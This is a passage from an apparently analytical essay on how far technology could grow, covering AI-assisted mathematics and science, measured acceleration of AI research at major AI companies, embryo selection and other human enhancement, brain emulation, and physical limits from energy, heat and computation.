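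The exponents might now fall much further. They can't go below 1 for 3SUM, because a computer has to read every number in the list, or below 2 for shortest paths, because it has to write down the length of every route. Nobody knows how close to those limits they can get. Matrix multiplication (multiplying tables of numbers) suggests that progress could stall well before reaching them. Its exponent fell from 3 to 2.81 in 1969 and to 2.38 by 1990, then by less than 0.01 in the next thirty years. The only proven limit is 2, so either better methods are very hard to find or the true limit is higher.

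AI made steady but modest progress on elliptic curves, a family of equations central to number theory. A curve's rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. The highest known rank rose from at least 28 in 2006 to at least 29 in 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). An increase of three in four months is fast by past standards, but the searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

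Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit, and the new records prove only that any limit must be at least 32. Park, Poonen and colleagues (2019) argued in *A heuristic for boundedness of ranks of elliptic curves* that probably only finitely many curves have a rank above 21. If so, there is a highest rank, and searchers could keep setting records until they reached it.

### Proofs and experiments

A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks every step. Wrong attempts therefore do little harm. If 9,999 out of 10,000 agents fail, the checker rejects their work and accepts the one proof that succeeds.

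The same kind of check also makes AI systems easier to train. Chan and colleagues explain that in mathematics and coding, developers let a model make its own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. They expect that progress in biology may have to rely more on real-world tests, which are slower, more expensive and less reliable.

Suppose one new drug candidate in 10,000 works and testing each one in animals costs $10,000. Finding the one that works could cost $100 million, no matter how quickly AI proposed the candidates. Clinical trials would then take years. The success of 10,000 agents in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about what they could do in medicine.

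By predicting which candidates will fail, an AI system can reduce the number a laboratory has to test from 10,000 to 100. These predictions are most reliable where scientists already have plenty of data.

Testing already seems to be holding some scientists back. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. Models with weak links predict the same pattern.

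Even if scientists spent all the saved time on research, seven hours would be a modest gain. Someone who works 45 hours a week could do about 18 per cent more. With λ = 1 and β = 3, raising all research effort by 18 per cent would eventually make technology about 6 per cent more advanced than otherwise, but would not permanently change its growth rate.

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a trial with early-2025 tools, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so that figure is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with self-reported savings.

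### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

More research may also bring less progress if everyone works on the same things. A study in *Nature* by Hao and colleagues (2026) examined scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63 per cent.

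AI may not have caused the whole difference in output, since productive scientists may be more likely to use it. The narrowing is small by comparison, but it could matter more than its size suggests if the neglected topics were the ones most likely to open up new fields. One possible cause is the "streetlight effect", in which researchers look where AI works best, usually where there is already a lot of data. If scientists with similar tools have similar ideas, λ would fall as well.

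AI can also draw research towards neglected topics. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a finding by Hill and Stein that, after its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. The effect may depend on whether an AI system fills in missing data or works only where data are already plentiful.

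*Bridging Distant Ideas* offers a theory of how competition could narrow research. In its model, companies innovate by combining existing ideas and choose how far apart those ideas are. Combining ideas from distant fields succeeds less often than combining similar ones, but leads to a larger advance when it does. A company that succeeds has a monopoly until somebody else invents something better.

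In this model, AI makes ambitious research more attractive by helping companies combine ideas from distant fields. But it also speeds up their competitors, so each monopoly ends sooner and a risky project earns less even if it succeeds. Under certain conditions, automating a few research tasks makes companies more ambitious, but automating many leads them back to small improvements.

Growth can still rise when companies choose smaller improvements, because they make them more often, but it slows if the improvements shrink fast enough. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that when each innovation adds little enough to knowledge, companies choose less ambitious research than would be best for society. Public funding might then help, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues in which research stops being profitable.

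This is a theoretical result, and the *Nature* study doesn't test it. Most scientists who write papers are not trying to earn monopoly profits, so the narrowing probably has other causes. Joshua Gans's model reverses the order of the effects. In it, moderately capable AI encourages scientists to fill gaps between things they already know, and only very capable AI leads them to more novel research. Theory therefore does not settle whether better AI would narrow research or broaden it.

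### Acceleration inside AI companies

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine because researchers can test most ideas on computers but need a lot of computing capacity to do so. Companies have also given AI systems more work in this field than in any other. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

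METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure directly how much faster the research is going, which can't be inferred from AI's rising share of the work. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. On an index that combines many tests of AI ability, Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

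The estimate depends on METR's method: other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, after allowing for the extra computing capacity that Anthropic gave its researchers.

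Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that the company said it did so to avoid helping other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing capacity between safety and improving its models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the most useful part for judging the long run.

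OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a more direct measure, the share of research tasks that AI agents finish without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

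These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. The figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work as they got better, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Success rates also don't measure how much each task matters, so an agent that monitors training runs perfectly would score well even though its monitoring doesn't make the runs any shorter.

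Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. One new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing capacity and investment in its organisation. Since the index is internal, outsiders can't compare it with the one METR used.

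At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company may have changed its position in the weeks between the two statements, but both could also be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a lot while the index rises no faster than before.

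### Better algorithms and more computing capacity

How long AI research could keep accelerating depends partly on whether its progress comes from better software or more chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth in AI abilities in recent years. The article includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular tasks.

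Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, which is less than outsiders had generally assumed. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the company has not published a figure for each model, so its strongest ones may have used more. Kaplan still calls computing capacity perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

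"Algorithmic progress" can include better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published methods and public data sets dating from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little less than a doubling each year. The experiment used about a ten-millionth of the computation in a training run of 10^26 calculations, so the balance could be different for large models. If data are the main source of progress, progress could slow once developers have found and cleaned the best text. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace past 2028, though models can also learn from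 data they generate themselves.

### How much extra research a doubling takes

METR's estimate also gives a rough idea of how strongly returns diminish. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. For example, if better software used to account for 60 per cent of the growth in AI abilities and larger training runs for the other 40 per cent, and training runs kept growing at the same rate, software would have to improve 2.7 times as fast for overall growth to double.

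Researchers also need computing capacity for experiments. If this capacity matters as much as their own work, the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. To make progress 2.7 times as fast without extra capacity, researchers would have to get 2.7², or about 7, times as much done. Cotra estimates a range of roughly 4 to 9 times, and raises the figure to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's figure, but developers misjudged their own productivity in similar self-reports in 2025.

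If these figures are about right, a tenfold increase in researchers' work has doubled the rate of progress, and AI's contribution would have to keep growing to sustain the new pace. The acceleration at Anthropic is therefore compatible with steeply diminishing returns, as long as AI's contribution grows fast enough to outweigh them.

Whether it would do so after full automation depends on r, the returns to research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about eighteen months. But the limited data available also suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if the computing capacity that experiments need grows in proportion to the size of the largest training runs, and nobody has yet measured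 whether it does.

### Why acceleration cannot reveal a ceiling

All these measurements concern how fast research is going now. They say very little about where it might stop, because, as in Ord's equation, a ceiling hardly slows growth until technology gets close to it. A simple version, with a ceiling at M, is:

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/M)

When A is 1 per cent of M, growth is only 1 per cent slower than it would be without a ceiling. The table shows technology that starts at 1 and would double every year if nothing limited it.

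| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1 million | Ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 91 |

After three years, technology with a ceiling at 100 is only 7 per cent behind technology with no ceiling. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is far too wide to detect a difference of that size. Seven years later, progress with the ceiling has nearly stopped, while progress without one continues at full speed. Even ten years of perfect data would barely be enough to distinguish a ceiling at 1 million from no ceiling.

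Growth that is speeding up hides a ceiling even better. The explosive path in the opening table follows dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε = 0.5. Multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − A/M) adds a ceiling, and the growth rate then becomes:

cA^0.5 (1 − A/M)

This rate keeps rising until A reaches a third of M. A civilisation could therefore see only acceleration until its technology reached a third of its maximum level.

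A slowdown would be hard to interpret too. Scores might level off only because the tests had become too easy, and METR notes that Anthropic's models are close to full marks on more and more of the tests in its index. Progress itself would slow if companies stopped increasing the computing capacity they devote to research, even if a great deal were left to discover.

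## Evidence from biology: what enhanced humans could add

Embryo selection, gene editing or drugs could also make people better researchers, and engineers might copy human brains into software. In the idea production function, a researcher who is twice as productive counts as two researchers, so enhancement can raise L even while the population shrinks. As with schooling, though, growth stays higher only while each generation is more capable than the last.

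### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much selecting embryos could raise intelligence. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Choosing the best of ten would then add 11.5 points on average, as *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports. Choosing the best of two would add 4.2 points, the best of a hundred 18.8 and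 the best of a thousand 24.3. Extra embryos add less and less because a bell curve has a thin tail, as with extra draws in the search for ideas.

The figure of 7.5 points assumes a very good predictor. Embryos of the same couple have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people, so if a score predicts a share R² of the variation in IQ across the population, the predicted IQs of the embryos have this standard deviation:

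15 × √(R²/2)

This equals 7.5 only if the score explains 50 per cent of the variance in IQ (R²). In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested a real score that explained only 4.3 per cent. They paired the genomes of young Greek men at random and simulated the embryos each pair might produce. Among ten embryos, the one with the highest score had a predicted IQ about 3 points above the average embryo's. Among five, a typical number for one round of IVF, the gain was about 2.5 points.

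Scores have improved since then, but people disagree about how far they can go. Branwen (2016), in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated that common genetic variants account for at least 33 per cent of the variation in IQ scores, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses sibling comparisons, which give 14 per cent and a limit of about 6 points. Sibling comparisons are more relevant here. A score may predict IQ across the population partly because parents with certain genes also raise their children differently, which doesn't help anyone choose between embryos of the same parents. However, short IQ tests are noisy, which makes the genetic share look smaller than it is.

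The table applies the formula to each estimate. Its figures for the 2019 score are slightly higher than those from the simulation.

| Share of IQ variation predicted | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 per cent (score tested in 2019) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 14 per cent (limit from siblings) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10 | 13 |
| 33 per cent (limit from common variants) | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15 | 20 |
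| 50 per cent (Shulman and Bostrom) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 19 | 24 |

Actual gains would be smaller, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Allowing for these losses, Branwen expected patients at two sets of clinics to gain only 0.4 and 0.7 points with the scores of 2016. The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues calculate that a selected child with a predicted IQ of 106 could easily have an IQ anywhere from 88 to 125. They also examined 28 large families whose children had grown up, and in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

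The first baby chosen with a polygenic score was born in 2020, according to Branwen. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that professional societies still warn the method isn't ready for clinics.

### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Much larger gains might come from iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman first described in 2009. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round might take six months or less, so ten rounds would take about five years, compared with 250 years for ten human generations. If each round added 11.5 IQ points, ten would add 115, but selection would reduce the variation among embryos, so later rounds would probably add less. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* puts the possible gain at several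 standard deviations. *New Paper* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, suggests that only this method and brain emulation might raise human intelligence enough to affect how people handle advanced AI.

Nobody has done this with human embryos, and the main obstacle is making healthy eggs and sperm from stem cells. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* explains that to develop into a healthy baby, a cell needs both the right genes and the right epigenetic state (the chemical marks that control which genes are active). Cells grown in a laboratory also pick up mutations, including some that can cause cancer.

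The same overview, by a self-described non-biologist, is optimistic about these problems, suggesting that scientists could sequence the cells regularly, discard damaged ones, and test the methods on monkeys first. It estimates that the whole effort would be much smaller than the Manhattan Project. But animal tests can't fully establish that a person would stay healthy for eighty years. Branwen also estimates that the first embryos could cost between $1 million and $100 million, so many couples would probably have to share embryos unrelated to them, which might make them reluctant.

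### Gene editing

Gene editing uses molecules such as CRISPR to cut or alter DNA at a chosen place. Children have been born from edited embryos, but editing for intelligence would be much harder because thousands of genetic variants affect it.

Suppose that 10,000 variants matter equally, that each has a better and a worse version that are equally common, and that together they account for half the variation in IQ. Each better copy then adds about 0.15 points, so a gain of 15 points would take 100 successful edits. People have two copies of each gene, so the average person has 10,000 of the 20,000 possible better copies. Replacing the 10,000 worse copies would add 1,500 points.

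If the effects of genetic variants kept adding up, ordinary variation could in principle support far more change than embryo selection can deliver. But that total shouldn't be taken literally, because scientists have measured those effects only in people within the normal range, and changing thousands of variants at once might have quite different results. Even an IQ of 200 corresponds to about one person in 80 billion, ten times the number of people alive, so no one knows what such a score would mean.

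Editors also need to know which variants cause the difference. A polygenic score can use a harmless variant that is usually inherited with the causal one, but editing the harmless variant would do nothing. Selection avoids this problem because it keeps long stretches of DNA intact. In principle, scientists could avoid both limits by synthesizing a whole genome. Branwen estimated that this would cost about $1 billion and probably remain out of reach for decades.

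### Drugs and brain interfaces

Drugs and implants could help people who are already researchers, without the long wait for children to grow up. *SRG 4*, part of a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises Bostrom's case that the gains would be limited. Better nutrition brings modest improvements, mainly to people with deficiencies. The summary's largest figure for a supplement is 3 IQ points from creatine, and Branwen says only that a gain of that size would not be surprising.

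Brain implants have relieved the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and let paralysed people communicate or move robot arms. Bostrom doubts that they would make healthy people much more intelligent. Surgery is risky, the eyes already take in information quickly, and the slow step is probably making sense of it. People also couldn't download knowledge from one another directly, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. An implant could give its user a faster connection to an AI system, but the AI would then do most of the additional thinking.

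### From test scores to discoveries

Higher IQs would speed up research only if more intelligent people made more discoveries. Robertson and colleagues, whose work *SRG 4* cites, found that even among students in the top 1 per cent for mathematical ability, test scores predicted differences in later careers. This is evidence against the idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold. But careers are not the same as discoveries, and the students probably differed in ambition, interests and opportunities too. *SRG 4* leaves open how much better a person with an IQ of 150 would be at genetics research than one with an IQ of 120, and there are no data on people more able than anyone who has ever lived.

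A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of exceptional people. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If everyone's IQ rose by 6 points, one in 215 would, about 3.5 times as many. However, Branwen doubts that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever use IVF. If a tenth of children gained 6 points, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 25 per cent. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology would eventually be 8 per cent more advanced than otherwise, even if all research depended on these people.

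The twentieth century provides a rough test of whether higher intelligence speeds up progress. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of it, a trend known as the Flynn effect. A rise of 15 points over fifty years should have multiplied the number of people above a fixed score of 145 by about 17. Productivity growth did not speed up, so a higher average score doesn't guarantee faster progress. Ideas were getting harder to find over the same period, and the extra ability may have helped to keep growth from falling further. Or people may mainly have got better at the kinds of puzzles in the tests.

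### A doubling in every generation

Suppose, more optimistically, that enhancement doubled each person's research output every 25-year generation. With a constant population, research labour would grow by (ln 2)/25, or 2.8 per cent a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology would grow by a third of that and double every 75 years. This growth rate, about 0.9 per cent a year, is somewhat slower than US productivity growth since 1950. If the population shrank by 0.5 per cent a year, technology would still grow by about 0.8 per cent a year.

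After ten generations, each person would achieve about 1,000 times as much as a researcher today, and technology would be ten times as advanced. If the biological gains then ran out, technological growth would halve within 36 years and halve again over the next 72. Technology would double only once in the 250 years after the gains ended, compared with more than three times during the ten generations of enhancement. If the population were shrinking, technology would eventually plateau at about 1.8 times its level when the gains ended.

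Enhancing humans could matter more if machines never learned certain tasks. If people improved at those tasks by 2.8 per cent a year, instead of the 0.5 per cent that Jones and Tonetti assume, long-run growth would be more than five times as fast for as long as the gains lasted.

A commenter on *SRG 4* adapted I. J. Good's argument about machines to people, suggesting that an "ultraintelligent person" could make even better people, leading to an intelligence explosion. Each round would take far longer than it would with machines. Suppose four successive generations were 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as productive as their parents. Research output per person would rise about 1,000-fold in a century. That is faster than exponential growth, but four generations are too few for anything like the explosions in the software models, and the time between generations could not fall much.

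Iterated embryo selection wouldn't remove this delay. It could fit many rounds of breeding into a few years, but the resulting children would still have to grow up before they could improve the method. A child born from an embryo chosen in 2026 would start doing research around 2050.

### Emulating whole brains

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal processes that cause a particular brain's behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from imitation with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write in the same style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

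In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described how this might work. Scientists would preserve a brain, then slice it thinly and scan it, which would destroy the original. They would use the images to work out how its neurons connect, and run the resulting model on a computer.

Progress since then has been substantial but uneven. The cost of mapping a neuron and its connections fell from about $16,500 for the small worm *C. elegans* to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Scientists have mapped complete brains of adult fruit flies, and computer models of the worm reproduce some of its behaviour. But no one has simultaneously recorded every signal from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

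Even at $1 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $86 billion, though newer microscopes might do it for less. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons suggests that the first human brain emulation could be built by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars if emulations of much smaller brains succeed first, but that it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

The most obvious reason for doubt is that scientists still can't faithfully emulate a worm, despite having had a complete map of its few hundred neurons for almost forty years. Zanichelli and colleagues blame much of this on missing data. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly neurons affect each other, and scientists have rarely recorded activity and mapped connections in the same animal. Zanichelli's team proposes collecting both kinds of data, along with molecular measurements, in worms, flies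 and fish to find out which details matter. The plan is sensible, but it could show that an emulation needs far more detail than a scan of a human brain could capture.

Learning may be harder still. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, points out that most demonstrations keep the connections between neurons fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it couldn't form new memories, so it would be useless as a researcher. But the memo argues that scientists might need to discover the rules of learning only once, because people differ mainly in their wiring. Small errors in those rules could still change an emulation's personality or judgement, much as long-term drug use can.

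### Copies, speed and cost

If emulations worked, they would have much the same effect in the growth equations as AI. One successful scan could provide any number of trained researchers, so L would depend on computing capacity instead of births. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines companies making vast numbers of copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. A typical copy thinks roughly 1,000 times as fast as a human, and the economy doubles about every month. Most of this growth comes from making more copies and computers and doesn't require anyone to become more intelligent.

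Current hardware falls far short of this. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at most five times as fast as a person. An hour of thought would therefore cost at least $4,000 to $16,000, or 40 to 160 times as much as a researcher paid $100 an hour. If the cost of computing halved every two years, emulations would match that wage after 11 to 15 years. But AI systems would also be cheaper by then, and according to the memo, emulations could probably never compete with them.

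Emulations might also improve more slowly than AI, because engineers can simplify an emulation only so far before it stops working like the original brain, while AI developers can redesign their software freely. In the earlier example with β = 3 and computing capacity growing by 20 per cent a year, technology grows by 10 per cent a year. If emulations never became more efficient, technology would grow by only 6.7 per cent a year. That is still about seven times as fast as in the example of enhanced children, but this growth would last only as long as computing capacity kept growing.

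## Calculations from physics: energy, matter and computation

Computing capacity can keep growing only while there is more energy to run computers and more matter to build them. Physicists know roughly how much of both a civilisation could ever reach, so they can calculate some long-run limits instead of extrapolating from past growth.

### How long exponential growth could last

World energy use has grown by 2 to 3 per cent a year for about a century. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy starts from the present 18 trillion watts and assumes growth of 2.3 per cent a year, which is tenfold every century. At that rate, energy use would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 400 years, the Sun's entire output in 1,300 years, and the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy in 2,400 years. The last step is impossible because even light takes 100,000 years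 to cross the galaxy.

Heat would become a problem on Earth long before that. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Sunlight supplies about 240 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, and human energy use adds about 0.035. By Murphy's formula, the surface would reach the boiling point of water once human energy use added about 520 watts per square metre, 15,000 times the present amount. Growth of 2.3 per cent a year would reach that level in just over 400 years. After about 1,000 years of such growth, the surface would be as hot as the Sun's, according to *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, an earlier article by Murphy in Scientific American.

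Murphy offers these figures as an illustration, not a forecast, and notes that the growth of energy use has already slowed. Solar panels on the ground would add little heat, but they couldn't collect more sunlight than reaches the ground, and demand would exceed that amount at about the same time. A civilisation could escape both limits by moving its industry into space.

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a similar calculation for the whole economy. At 2 per cent growth a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3×10^70 times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. An economy that doubled every year could continue for at most about 250 years, and one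 that doubled every month for about 20.

Slower growth avoids this problem. If the economy grew each year by 2 per cent of its *present* size, it would be only 165 times as large after 8,200 years. Karnofsky's arithmetic is therefore a strong argument against ten thousand more years of exponential growth, but not against growth that continues forever at a falling percentage rate.

### Value without more matter

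One reply is that economic value doesn't depend on the number of atoms. A good computer program needs no more matter than a bad one, and even a small amount of matter can be arranged in an enormous number of ways.

Karnofsky answers this in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* by supposing that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. Karnofsky calculates that this would be worth 3×10^78 times today's economy, and that 2 per cent growth would get there in 9,150 years. The calculation uses 3×10^8 seconds for a year, but the true figure is about 3×10^7. Correcting this shortens the time only to about 9,000 years, because the economy grows tenfold every 116 years at 2 per cent, so the argument still holds. Another 1,200 years of growth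 would require each person's year to be 20 billion times more valuable still.

Karnofsky doesn't claim to have proved that this is impossible. The argument also assumes that 2 per cent growth means people really get 2 per cent more of whatever they value. Official statistics mostly compare each year with the one before, so a measured index could perhaps keep rising without anyone being 10^70 times better off, though it would then no longer mean much.

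Murphy objects on economic grounds. World output has grown by about 3 per cent a year and energy use by about 2 per cent, because the energy needed per dollar of output has fallen by about 1 per cent a year. If energy and materials stopped growing when they accounted for half the economy, while total output kept rising tenfold every century, their share would fall to 5 per cent after one century and 0.5 per cent after two. Food and energy would become almost free, even though people couldn't live without them and nobody could produce more. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because one rich person could buy the whole supply and raise the price.

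This is the weak-link argument applied to natural resources, and it implies that energy and food should take a growing share of spending. Food became much cheaper relative to incomes in rich countries, but farmers were producing more of it at the time. Better technology could still postpone the limit by getting more out of each unit of energy. Murphy accepts that innovation could continue after economic growth ends.

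### How far technology is from its limits

Some machines have little room left to improve. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient, and that the best white LEDs are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. If lighting kept improving by 2.3 per cent a year, it would reach that limit before the end of the century.

Other technologies are much further away. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap for brain emulation, has been working on a book called *Grand Futures* about the limits that a maturing civilisation would face, as 80,000 Hours reports. The gaps differ greatly between fields:

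- When it is 10 °C outside and 20 °C indoors, a perfect heat pump could deliver about 29 units of heat for each unit of electricity. Real ones deliver about 4.
- Crops in a typical field turn about 0.1 per cent of the sunlight into food, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20 per cent into electricity.
- Only about 1 per cent of the energy that mines use to crush rock goes into breaking it.

For research by machines, the most important gap is in computing. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, states that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. *Universe creation on a computer* uses this to limit how fast a computer can process information:

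bits per second ≤ power / (kT ln 2)

At room temperature (about 300 kelvin), the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, kT ln 2, is 2.9×10^−21 joules. An H100 AI chip uses about 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second, so each operation uses about 7×10^−13 joules. If each operation erases about 1,000 bits, which is a rough assumption, the minimum energy per operation is 2.9×10^−18 joules. The chip uses about 240,000 times this minimum, so its efficiency could double about 18 times before reaching the limit. A computer that avoided erasing information could in principle use even less energy, but it would have to run very slowly.

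Two other limits are much more remote. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation at about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region can hold, given its size and energy. For a kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre, the cap is about 10^43 bits. Energy would run short first, because at room temperature the Sun's entire output is enough to erase only about 10^47 bits per second, a thousandth of what Bremermann's limit allows for a single kilogram.

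*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) reviews the physical limits on very large computers, including communication delays. Light takes about half a second to cross a computer the size of Jupiter. If the computer's parts thought a million times as fast as people, they would do about five days' worth of human thinking in that time. A mind of that size might therefore behave more like a society whose members communicate slowly than like a single mind.

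The Sun's output is about 2×10^13 times present human energy use, and computers could become about 10^5 times as efficient, so computing capacity could rise about 10^18-fold if research kept the same share of energy. In the earlier example with β = 3, steady growth requires computing capacity to rise with the square of technology, so this increase would support a 10^9-fold improvement in technology. The Sun could therefore sustain growth of 1 per cent a year for roughly 2,000 years, after which growth would slow.

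### Expansion at the speed of light

Other stars could provide more energy, but reaching them takes time. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation that has been expanding for t years can't occupy more than a sphere with a radius of t light-years. The sphere's volume, and roughly the number of stars in it, grows as t³. Ord calls growth beyond the solar system "slow and cubic". Cubic growth is 0.3 per cent a year after a thousand years and 0.0003 per cent a year after a million.

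The idea production function gives the effect on technology. The following calculation assumes that AI does all the research, so L = CA, that computing capacity C grows as t³, and that λ is 1 and β is 3. The equation then becomes:

dA/dt = δCA^(−1)

Writing C as C_1 t³, where C_1 is a constant, and multiplying both sides by A gives A dA = δC_1 t³ dt. Integrating both sides gives:

A² = (δC_1/2) t⁴ + constant

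Technology therefore grows as t² for large t. It has no upper bound, but its growth rate, 2/t, tends to zero. Each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before.

The galaxy is a thin disc, so once the civilisation had spread farther than the disc is thick, the number of stars it occupied would grow only as t² until it reached other galaxies. The table compares these cases under the same assumptions.

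| Computing capacity | Technology in the long run | Growth rate after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Grows as t^(1/2) | 0.005 per cent a year |
| Grows as t² | Grows as t^(3/2) | 0.015 per cent a year |
| Grows as t³ | Grows as t² | 0.02 per cent a year |
| Finite in total over all time | Reaches a ceiling | Depends on how fast it is used |

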